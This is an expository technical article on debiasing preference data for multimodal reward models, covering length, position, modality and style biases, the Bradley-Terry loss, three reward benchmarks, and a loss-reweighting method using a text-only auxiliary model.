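# Debiasing preference data for multimodal reward models: length, answer order and neglect of the image

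## How preference pairs train a multimodal reward model

A multimodal reward model is a neural network that judges answers to prompts containing an image or a video as well as text. Developers of AI assistants cannot pay people to compare every answer their systems write, so they collect a limited number of comparisons, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it in place of human judges elsewhere. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing one prompt and two answers. A person or another AI system has marked the better answer "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". These pairs often contain patterns unrelated to quality, and the reward model learns those too.

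A reward model might be given a photograph of two red mugs next to a kettle on a kitchen counter, the question "How many mugs are on the counter?" and two answers. One answer is "Two." The other is "There are three mugs: two red ones beside the kettle and a blue one by the sink, so someone has probably just made tea for guests." The second answer is more fluent and detailed, but there is no blue mug in the photograph. A good reward model scores "Two." higher, and it needs the photograph to do so because you can't tell the correct count from the wording of either answer.

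Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, or for shorter ones after over-correction. It favors the three-mug answer because that answer has more words. Position bias is a preference that depends on where an answer appears in the judge's prompt, so swapping the two answers flips the verdict. Modality bias is reliance on one kind of input, here nearly always the text, when the image should decide. A model with a strong modality bias would barely change its scores for these two answers if the photograph showed three mugs or a dog instead. Style bias is a link between the label and a way of writing. If the chosen answers in the training data came from a system that writes full sentences and the rejected ones from a system that writes clipped replies, "Two." is at a disadvantage because it is clipped.

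Position and length bias were already known from text-only judging. Modality bias has also been studied, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes that most of that work concerns models that write answers, whereas a judge has to check whether the question, image and answer fit together, which tests of answer writing do not cover. The biases also overlap. The answer with the invented mug could win because of its length, its style or the judge's neglect of the photograph, and one wrong verdict is not enough to tell which.

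### What the scores are for

In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to one prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model has a length bias, the system returns the longest answer more often than the best one.

The pressure is stronger in reinforcement learning, because training keeps changing the answering model in whatever direction raises its score. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That evidence comes entirely from text-only chat, so it doesn't show how far vision-language models (language models that also accept images) behave the same way.

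Reward models can also label further data, a cheap and scalable alternative to manual annotation (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *DT2IT-MRM*), but a biased reward model passes its bias on to every model trained on its labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the answering model directly on the pairs. Its loss has the same form as the one explained below, but it replaces the score with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference copy, so biased pairs bias the answering model too.

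The two main types of reward model are discriminative and generative. A discriminative reward model is a vision-language model in which the part that predicts the next word has been replaced with a small "reward head" that outputs one number. It usually reads each answer on its own. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write and gives its verdict in words, often after reading both answers together. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid that first writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer with the critique as added input.

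A reward model that reads one answer at a time cannot favour the first or second position, but a generative judge with both answers in its prompt can. Discriminative models usually read answers separately. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents an exception that scores N answers in a single pass, up to N times faster, so this design needs to be checked for order effects again.

Neither type scores higher on every test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the main types on the same data in *BaseReward*. Their plain discriminative model scored 70.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, two tests described below. A generative model that reasons at length before giving its verdict scored 76.8% and 71.4%. They continued with the discriminative type, largely because it is simpler and needs far less compute to run during reinforcement learning.

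### The Bradley-Terry loss

Discriminative models nearly all learn from the same objective, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. In the notation of Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, slightly simplified, $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a^{+}$ the chosen answer, $a^{-}$ the rejected one and $r$ the score:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v,q,a^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

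The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one. Suppose the model gives "Two." a score of 1.2 and the three-mug answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is about 0.69, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

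The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and the amount added could vary from prompt to prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning by itself, and that the choice of comparisons determines what a reward model learns.

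A bias pays under this loss, and one can work out how much. Imagine a model that can detect nothing except which of two answers is longer, and that adds $b$ points to the longer one. In the training data the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -0.7\,\ln\sigma(b) - 0.3\,\ln\sigma(-b)$$

The average loss per pair has slope $\sigma(b) - 0.7$, so training pushes the length bonus $b$ toward the value where $\sigma(b) = 0.7$, which is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. At that value the average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 when the model ignores length ($b = 0$). A bonus of 2 raises it to 0.73, worse than ignoring length, because the loss grows too large on the 30% of pairs in which the shorter answer wins.

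In the mug example, suppose the network has also picked up something from the photograph that adds half a point to the score for "Two." The length bonus is larger, so the answer with the invented mug still scores 0.35 points higher, and the model gives it a 59% chance of being the better answer.

Unlike the length-only model, a real network fits length together with everything else it can detect. If longer answers win because they are more complete, and the network can recognise completeness, it learns a smaller bonus for length. A dataset in which longer answers win 70% of the time is therefore not defective for that reason alone. The problem arises when the network uses length as a substitute for a quality it detects poorly. The 70% rate is realistic. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li et al.) reports that the chosen answer was the longer one in 67.8% of training pairs in RLHF-V, a human-labelled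 dataset. The figure was 31.5% in POVID, where rejected answers were made by inserting errors into correct ones, and there the length-only model would learn a penalty of about 0.78 points.

### Where a bias gets in

Errors most obviously enter preference data through the annotator's judgement. An AI annotator, meaning a vision-language model that labels or scores answers, may give a wrong label because it miscounts the mugs in a photograph or favours the fuller answer even when the photograph contradicts it. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues object to datasets built by asking a proprietary model to compare answers without a reference answer, because the comparison is unreliable if the model cannot solve the question. Human labels avoid some of these errors but require a lot of labour. *MM-RLHF* used more than 50 annotators for two months, and each question in its long-answer image category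 took over eight minutes on average.

The effect of an annotator's position bias on a discriminative reward model depends on how the answers were ordered. The model is not given the order of the answers, so if that order was random, the bias only adds noise to the labels. If the order was fixed, for example with one system's answers always first, the model learns the bias as a preference for that system's style.

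Even when the labels are correct, a reward model can learn the wrong cue because of how the answers were generated. The *MM-RLHF* dataset uses answers from a fixed set of models, with the answers ranked by humans. Stronger models win more often, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *DT2IT-MRM*, so a reward model can lower its loss by recognising the stronger model's writing style.

Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give this a mathematical form. In an idealised setting, with chosen and rejected answers drawn independently and no limit on the functions the model can fit, the best score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, up to scale,

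$$s^{*}(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

where $p$ is the probability of meeting that answer among the chosen ones, $q$ the probability of meeting it among the rejected ones, and $C$ a constant. The ratio contains no term for truth. Whatever separates the two groups goes into the score, be it accuracy, authorship, length or turn of phrase.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, using human-written captions as chosen and machine-written captions of the same images as rejected. The resulting reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. When used for best-of-N selection, it picked the caption with more hallucinations (claims about things the image does not show) in every condition they tried. A plausible explanation is that the layer had learned to tell human prose from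 machine prose, which doesn't help when both candidates are machine-written.

Training adds a bias of its own, because networks tend to learn easy features first. An image holds many fine-grained details, such as shapes, textures and backgrounds, while a caption is compact. Li and colleagues argue in *The Devil Is in the Details* that this imbalance makes patterns in the text easier to learn than patterns that require the image. The loss function strengthens this bias. A pair's effect on the network's weights is proportional to $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the current lead of the chosen answer. This factor is 0.5 when the network scores both answers equally. If a verbal cue already puts the chosen answer 3 points ahead, the factor falls to about 0.05, and the pair does very little to train the network to use the image. The result is a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts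 the label without the image in one dataset but fails in others. Li and colleagues found such shortcuts strong enough that reward models trained without any images did nearly as well as ordinary ones when the test data came from the same source as the training data.

The network, as well as the preference data, can affect how a reward model learns to score length. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained scoring layers on top of two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using pairs built from the same bank of captions. Most pairs matched in length, and in the rest the rejected caption was about 5% shorter. The learned effect of length had opposite signs in the two models.

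### Three benchmarks

Researchers compare multimodal reward models mainly on three sets of held-out pairs. The score is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 preference pairs: 749 about hallucination, 318 about reasoning and 183 general requests. *DT2IT-MRM* uses a version with 1,247. For the hallucination and general pairs, Li, Wei and colleagues pooled existing preference datasets, had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times in random order, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. People then checked those pairs and retained 932. For the reasoning pairs, the team used answers from commercial models and matched them so that their word counts differed by no more than about 10%. Filtering for pairs that the small models got wrong makes the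 test hard by design and explains why some models do much worse than chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used as filters, got 19.1% on hallucination. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models originally tested, with 67.2% overall. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) reports 83.5% for its own model.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is the largest of the three, with 5,211 pairs. The released version has 4,711, because the licence of one source, a collection of hateful memes, kept 500 out. The pairs cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning (mathematics and coding), safety, and short questions about images. For knowledge and mathematics, the team sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a right one with a wrong one, so that the pair would differ in correctness and not in style. Experts discarded right answers that rested on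 faulty reasoning. Other parts have no such control. In one set of LaTeX coding tasks, the chosen answer is always the original source code and the rejected one is always a model's attempt, so the two answers in every pair have different authors.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs. Zhang and colleagues built it by drawing ten examples at random from each category of their *MM-RLHF* dataset, and each example has several ranked answers that yield multiple pairs. Besides plain accuracy, they report "Acc+", the share of examples in which the model orders every pair correctly, which puts more weight on close calls. With 170 pairs, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way, and the true margin is larger because pairs from the same example are not independent. Like its parent dataset, the benchmark ranks answers from different models against each other.

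### Why accuracy does not measure bias

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 50 of them and the shorter answer in the other 50. One model gets 40 right in each half. Another gets all 50 right when the longer answer is better, but only 30 when the shorter one is. Both score 80%, but the second has a large length bias, which is visible only when the two halves are scored separately.

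VL-RewardBench reports that the difference in word count between chosen and rejected answers is centred on zero, and concludes that length does not bias the labels. A model therefore cannot rank higher just by favouring long answers, but the benchmark does not show whether a given model favours them. Similarly, randomising the answer order stops a judge from gaining by always picking the first answer, but any position bias then shows up in its total score only as unexplained errors.

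Some benchmark subsets reward a pattern in the text. In 508 pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, the question asks for an unwarranted guess about a person in a photograph, such as whether they are rich or poor, and the chosen answer is always "unclear". A model that favours that word scores perfectly without the photograph. In the *BaseReward* experiments, a reward model trained on the text-only dataset Tulu-3 reached 94.7% on this subset, while one trained on the multimodal dataset R1-Reward reached 38.2%. If every pair counts equally, this gap changes the overall benchmark score by about six points. Declining to guess is the right behaviour here, but a high score is not evidence that the model used the photograph.

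The same experiments by Zhang and colleagues show a broader version of the problem. Their reward model trained on Ultra-Hard, a set of 63,000 text-only pairs, averaged 71.5% across the three multimodal benchmarks, while one trained on MMPR, a set of 2 million multimodal pairs, averaged 64.0%. Both models could use images at test time, so this does not prove that the benchmarks can be solved without them. The text-only model also did badly where images matter most, scoring 62.6% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench against 95.5% for the MMPR model. But the average across the benchmarks is a poor measure of modality bias, because it was higher for the model trained on text-only pairs.

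Even the hallucination figure needs care, because VL-RewardBench took its hallucination pairs from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, and later teams train on all three datasets. A model trained on RLAIF-V got 92.4% on that part in the *BaseReward* tests. For those pairs the test is in-distribution, meaning that the test and training data were built the same way, so a text-only shortcut keeps working even if nobody has trained on the test pairs. The shortcut would fail on out-of-distribution tests, which use data built differently. Ordinary question-answering benchmarks have a related weakness. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used college-level test with images, without the images.

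The best argument for trusting a judge's benchmark accuracy is that it predicts the judge's usefulness. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues had six generative judges select among eight answers to each question from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Judges with higher benchmark accuracy tended to raise the answering models' scores more, with correlations of 0.946 and 0.914 for the two models. With GPT-4o as the judge, one model's score rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

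*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found, by contrast, that benchmark rank did not predict best-of-N rank across its scoring layers. It split a set of altered captions by whether CLIP, a standard model for matching images to text, could detect the alteration, and trained one scoring layer on each half. The two layers tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Another layer, retrained on the answering model's own errors, reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points but scored lower on every reward benchmark.

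These results can be reconciled because the two comparisons varied different things. The six judges ranged from weak to strong, and general ability may well drive both their accuracy and their usefulness. The scoring layers were added to frozen models of one family and differed mainly in the pairs that trained them. Changing the training pairs to remove a bias sets up the second kind of comparison, so a rise or fall in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence about the bias itself.

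## Three preference datasets tested without their images

To test whether preference datasets need their images, Li and colleagues removed the images from three datasets in *The Devil Is in the Details* and trained reward models on the remaining text. The datasets' labels come from different sources. In VLFeedback, an AI annotator scored the answers. In POVID, an AI system added errors to answers assumed to be right, and in RLHF-V, people corrected faulty answers.

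### Where the labels come from

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images and had at least four vision-language models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each instruction. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score is labelled as chosen, and tied pairs are dropped. The dataset has about 399,000 pairs. The scoring cost $0.004 per instruction, about 1/45 of the cost of human labelling.

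To check GPT-4V's labels, the team had people compare the answers in 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of the pairs, and with each other equally often. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misread the image. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote the answers, and it gave its own answers an average score of 4.70 out of 5. The next best model averaged 3.95 and the worst 2.35. GPT-4V may well have been the best of the 12, so the gap doesn't prove that it favoured itself. Either way, a reward model that recognises GPT-4V's prose can guess many of the labels.

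POVID (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*) builds its preference pairs from 17,000 examples in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a collection of questions and answers about images. The original answer is the chosen one, and GPT-4V rewrote it with errors to make the rejected one. In captions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changed the relations between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. In reasoning tasks, it corrupted the reasoning and, where necessary, the conclusion. For example, one caption describes two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the rejected version adds fishing poles that are not in the photograph.

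The chosen answers in POVID can be wrong too. Li and colleagues note in *VLFeedback* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA-Instruct material from text descriptions of the images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) warn in *RLHF-V* that data written this way contains hallucinations.

For their own dataset, Yu and colleagues showed people answers from a vision-language model called Muffin and asked them to correct only the wrong passages. The corrected version is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. Answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. The corrections mostly concern objects (41.2%), positions (20.3%) and numbers (16.5%).

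They adopted this format to keep irrelevant patterns out of the data, and they describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the real improvement, $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern that happens to go with the label, such as using certain words more often, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. Because the annotator changes only what is wrong, Yu and colleagues expect the two answers to differ in $Y_p$ alone. If they are right, a reward model without the images should do badly on RLHF-V, since it could no longer predict the label from the wording. The original RLHF-V set has 1,400 prompts, and Li and colleagues used a larger version with 5,665.

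### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Li and colleagues built discriminative reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, using a single linear layer as the reward head. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest for one pass over the data. For testing they held out 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 each from POVID and RLHF-V, with no image appearing in both the training and the test data. They then tested each model on all three test sets, with these accuracies in per cent:

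| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models average 91.4% on the three in-distribution tests and 68.1% on the six out-of-distribution tests. The model trained on POVID makes no mistakes on POVID but does no better than chance on RLHF-V, although the better answer in both datasets is the one with fewer invented details. A model that had learned to check answers against the image would do well on both.

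Dataset size explains little of this. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000 lowered its out-of-distribution average only from 79.3% to 78.8%, while POVID, with 16,000 instructions, gives 53.9%. VLFeedback has nearly five pairs per instruction, so the reduced set still contains about 14,500 pairs. That is slightly fewer than POVID has but more than the 5,265 training pairs in RLHF-V, so the experiment rules out size as the reason for POVID's poor transfer but is less conclusive about RLHF-V.

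Removing the images had very little effect on in-distribution results. Reward models trained and tested without images scored 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, on average 1.2 points below models given the images. They did poorly outside the dataset they were trained on, so what they learned from the wording was specific to that dataset.

This shows that a model can predict the labels without the images, but an ordinary reward model might still use the images when it has them. To check, the researchers tested the models trained with images after removing the images from the test data. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points, to 82.5%, 98.8% and 84.3% on the three datasets. So the ordinary models also got most of their in-distribution accuracy from the text.

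The 85.5% on RLHF-V is hard to reconcile with the expectation that corrections leave no shallow pattern behind. A plausible explanation is that Muffin repeatedly invents the same kinds of detail, which a network can learn to recognise. Recognising them helps in judging Muffin's answers, but much less in judging those of a model that invents different kinds of detail.

On VLFeedback, a reward model without any images matches GPT-4V's label 85.4% of the time, while people who could see the images matched it 76% of the time. The two figures come from different samples, and the human one is based on only 200 pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Even so, the difference suggests that something in the wording predicts GPT-4V's choices and has little to do with the quality people recognise. One possibility is that the wording reveals which answers GPT-4V wrote, since it rated its own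 answers highly.

### What gives the label away

Length is part of the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer is longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback's training pairs, compared with the 31.5% in POVID and 67.8% in RLHF-V mentioned earlier. A rule based only on length could therefore get at most 68.5% right on POVID by always picking the shorter answer, and about 60% on VLFeedback and 68% on RLHF-V by always picking the longer one. The models without images did far better on all three.

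Length may partly explain why models trained on one dataset sometimes fail on another. A model that has learned from POVID to favour short answers is at a disadvantage on RLHF-V, where the longer answer usually wins. But the model trained on RLHF-V reached 75.0% on POVID, where the shorter answer usually wins, so it must have learned something besides length that carries over.

The researchers also removed test pairs until chosen and rejected answers were equally long, and the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly. The models had still learned from training data with the original mix of lengths. The test shows that they can identify the chosen answer by other means when length doesn't help.

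An experiment by Li and colleagues in *VLFeedback* supports the same conclusion. They replaced GPT-4V's labels with a rule that the longest answer always wins, and trained the answering model Qwen-VL-Chat on the resulting pairs with DPO. Its score on the perception part of MME, a benchmark of short questions about images, fell from 1,439 to 1,334, whereas training with GPT-4V's labels raised it to 1,540. The labels evidently contain useful information besides length, though the team cautions that GPT-4V may favour wordy answers that are inaccurate.

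Li and colleagues give an example of a subtler cue in POVID. When GPT-4V rewrites an answer to include an error, it often adds description that the question did not ask for. A pair made this way from the mug photograph might contain the correct answer "Two mugs." and the incorrect answer "Three mugs, next to a blue toaster." A reward model can learn to penalise the unrequested detail without counting mugs. It would then wrongly prefer "Three mugs." to "Two mugs, next to a kettle.", because the extra detail is now in the correct answer. When the researchers made similar light edits to the two answers in a POVID example, neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one gave the correct answer the higher score. This is a single case, but it shows how a model can reach 100% on a dataset without learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

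### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To measure how much a reward model depends on such cues, Li and colleagues introduce a quantity they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation, or SFD. It requires two reward models with the same starting weights and the same training pairs, one trained with the images and one without. The text-only model divides an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the difference in the accuracy of the ordinary model between these two groups:

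$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{full} \mid \text{text right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{full} \mid \text{text wrong})$$

Suppose the text-only model gets 240 of 400 test pairs right. The ordinary model gets 216 of those 240 right, or 90%, and 80 of the other 160, or 50%. Its overall accuracy is 74% and its SFD is 40 points. The reward models in the study had an average SFD of 39.5 points, ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 across the six out-of-distribution tests.

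An SFD of zero would mean that the ordinary model does equally well whether or not the text-only model succeeds. Even a good reward model is unlikely to have an SFD of zero. If a test pair is mislabelled, two competent judges will both be marked wrong, with or without the image. Some textual evidence is also legitimate, for instance when only one answer addresses the question. A useful baseline would be the SFD between two reward models that both have the images and differ only in their random seed. Without that baseline, 39.5 points is a sign of heavy reliance on text, but shortcuts may not account for all of it.

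The researchers also tried giving the reward model more visual detail. InternVL2 divides a large image into pieces before encoding it, and they varied the maximum number of pieces. More pieces improved out-of-distribution accuracy for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V and left in-distribution accuracy about the same, but going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced SFD. Larger models did better overall, though the models trained on POVID failed on RLHF-V at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

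### Reweighting the pairs

Li and colleagues leave the data as it is and change how much each pair counts in training. They consider it impractical to remove the shortcuts, because a large dataset contains many patterns that its makers never notice.

During training they run a second reward model next to the main one. It starts from the same weights and sees the same questions and answers, but no images. For each pair, the main model has a Bradley-Terry loss $L_{\text{full}}$ and the text-only model has a loss $L_{\text{text}}$. From these two numbers they calculate a weight:

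$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{full}}}$$

The main model then trains on the average of $w \cdot L_{\text{full}}$ over all pairs, with $w$ treated as a constant in each update. The text-only model keeps training on its own unweighted loss, so it continues to learn whatever cues are in the wording. The researchers discard it after training. The finished reward model has the same structure as an ordinary one and takes the same computation to run, but training requires the computation for two models.

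In a pair with a text loss of 1.6 and a full loss of 0.4, the text-only model gives the chosen answer only a 20% chance of being better, while the full model gives it 67%. The image makes the difference, and the weight is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. In another pair, the text loss is 0.1 and the full loss is 0.3. The text-only model already gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of being better, and the weight is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

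A pair's weight multiplied by the factor $1 - \sigma(z)$ determines how strongly the pair changes the network during training. The factor is 0.33 for the pair that needs its image and 0.26 for the pair that does not, so in ordinary training the first pair has about 1.3 times the effect of the second. With the weights, it has about 4 times the effect.

Li and colleagues also relate the weight to information theory. Let $Y$ be the label, $T$ the text and $V$ the image. If both models have trained well, their average losses approximate the uncertainty that remains about the label, so that $L_{\text{text}} \approx H(Y \mid T)$ and $L_{\text{full}} \approx H(Y \mid T, V)$. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes:

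$$\rho = \frac{H(Y \mid T) - H(Y \mid T, V)}{H(Y \mid T)}$$

It follows that $H(Y \mid T, V) = (1 - \rho)\, H(Y \mid T)$. Substituting this into the weight and cancelling $H(Y \mid T)$ gives

$$w \approx \frac{H(Y \mid T)}{H(Y \mid T) + (1-\rho)\,H(Y \mid T)} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all uncertainty. For the first pair above, $\rho$ would be 0.75, which gives 0.8 as before. For the second pair it would be −2, which makes no sense as a fraction of uncertainty removed. The derivation holds for averages, where extra information cannot increase uncertainty. On a single pair, the model can do worse with the image than without it, and the weight then falls below 0.5. The formula explains the direction of the scheme's effect, but the scheme weights each pair separately, and the formula is not valid for single pairs.

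### What reweighting changed

With the weights, average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% and in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 23 points to 12. One would expect a small in-distribution loss from a model that relies less on cues that work there. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller versions of the model, out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion.

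SFD fell in all six out-of-distribution tests, which is better evidence about the bias than accuracy alone. However, SFD is close to what the method optimises, since the method gives more weight to pairs on which a text-only model fails. Testing the reweighted models without images would be a more independent check. If these models now depend on the images, their accuracy should fall by much more than the 2.8 points the ordinary models lost.

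The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. The questions came from MM-Vet, which tests a mix of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness on open questions, and MMHal-V, a hallucination test in which the grader also receives the image. Higher is better in every column:

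| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

With two of the standard reward models, choosing among 64 generated answers gave worse results than generating a single answer. Selection by the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, and selection by the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6. After reweighting, no reward model's selections scored below the single-answer baseline, although the POVID model's exceeded it on LLaVA-Bench by only half a point.

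Reweighting improved results in all nine comparisons. This consistency is more persuasive than any single difference, because a change such as 3.70 to 3.74 means little without error bars. However, GPT-4o graded all nine comparisons, and it may give fuller answers higher scores. If the reweighted models selected such answers, some of the improvement could come from that bias.

The choice of dataset also matters. The standard VLFeedback model beats the reweighted POVID and RLHF-V models on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. VLFeedback covers a wider range of tasks, and reweighting cannot add examples that a narrower dataset lacks.

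### When the label is wrong

The text may fail to predict a label because the label is wrong, but the weight is based on the assumption that the image must be needed in such cases.

Suppose short answers usually win in a dataset, and an annotator miscounts the mugs and marks the three-mug answer as chosen. The text-only model predicts that "Two." will win, so its loss is high, say 1.6. The main model also uses the photograph, which contradicts the label, so its loss is higher, say 2.4. The weight is 1.6/(1.6 + 2.4), or 0.4. That is half the weight of the useful pair in the earlier example, which offers some protection. But it is more than the 0.25 given to the correctly labelled pair that text could predict, and a badly wrong prediction has a large effect on the network anyway.

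The overall result depends on the mix. Imagine a dataset in which the text predicts 80% of the pairs, 10% need the image, and 10% have wrong labels that the text cannot predict, with the losses from these examples. Adding up the factor $1 - \sigma(z)$ for each group, with and without the weights, gives a rough idea of its share in training:

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Weight | Share of training effect, ordinary | Share of training effect, reweighted |
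|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predicts the label | 80% | 0.25 | 63% | 45% |
| Image needed | 10% | 0.80 | 10% | 23% |
| Wrong label | 10% | 0.40 | 27% | 32% |

Reweighting more than doubles the influence of the pairs that need their images, but it also slightly increases the influence of the wrong labels. With these invented numbers, the trade looks worthwhile. It would look worse if wrong labels greatly outnumbered the pairs that need their images, which could happen if the annotator often misread images.

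The method largely suppresses wrong labels that follow a pattern in the text, but it protects much less against random errors. If an AI annotator regularly prefers the longer answer, the text-only model learns to predict that preference, even when the annotator is wrong. In such a case the text loss might be 0.1 and the full loss 0.9, which gives the example a weight of only 0.1.

Both kinds probably occur in VLFeedback, where people disagreed with GPT-4V on 24% of the sampled pairs. Reweighting still improved best-of-64 selection with that dataset, so label noise at this level did not cancel the benefit. Li and colleagues do not vary the amount of noise. To find where the method stops helping, one could flip a known share of the labels in RLHF-V, say 10% and then 20%, and repeat the comparison. Cleaning the labels first, as *DT2IT-MRM* does, would reduce the risk.

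### Text-only pairs that improve multimodal judging

Two groups of researchers have found that preference pairs without images can improve a multimodal reward model, though one might expect them to make it worse if reliance on text is the problem.

The earlier comparison of Ultra-Hard and MMPR comes from a larger experiment in *BaseReward*. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets, starting from the same vision-language model each time. The models trained on five of the six text-only datasets averaged between 67.8% and 71.7% across the three multimodal benchmarks. Those trained on the five multimodal datasets averaged between 49.9% and 74.0%. R1-Reward, the best of the five, draws partly on VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

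The researchers attribute the success of the text-only data to its large share of mathematics and safety examples. This explains some of it, but the text-only datasets also scored between 83.0% and 85.8% on the short questions about images in Multimodal RewardBench, against 79.5% to 84.1% for the three multimodal datasets with detailed results. The reward models did receive the images in these tests. The underlying model could already interpret images before this training, and learning to judge from text-only pairs evidently did not destroy that ability.

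On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, models trained on the same text-only datasets scored only 57.6% to 62.6%, against 78.4% to 95.5% for those trained on the multimodal ones. Part of this difference may come from text-only shortcuts rather than from learning from images, because some of the multimodal training sets share sources with these test pairs.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, first trained a generative reward model on text-only data, keeping the parts of the network that process images frozen. They used 40,000 examples with written reasoning, then 400,000 pairs for reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching the labelled verdict in the right format. The next stage used 20,000 examples in which captions written by GPT-5 replaced the images and videos, and also trained the model to reproduce its caption-based reasoning from the visual input. The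 last stage used 20,000 examples with the images and videos themselves.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, against 66.6% for a generative model trained on the same multimodal data alone. When Wang and colleagues left out the text-only stage, accuracy fell by 12.7 points on general requests, 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. This also removed the initial training on written reasoning, so the drop cannot be attributed to the 400,000 pairs alone.

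The pattern across these categories suggests that text-only data mainly improves a reward model's judgment of general answer quality. In the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, however, the full procedure improved accuracy more on hallucination (from 65.4% to 80.5%) than on general requests (from 56.6% to 62.4%). Wang and colleagues tested the procedure without the text-only stage only at 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the smaller model's improvement on hallucination came from text.

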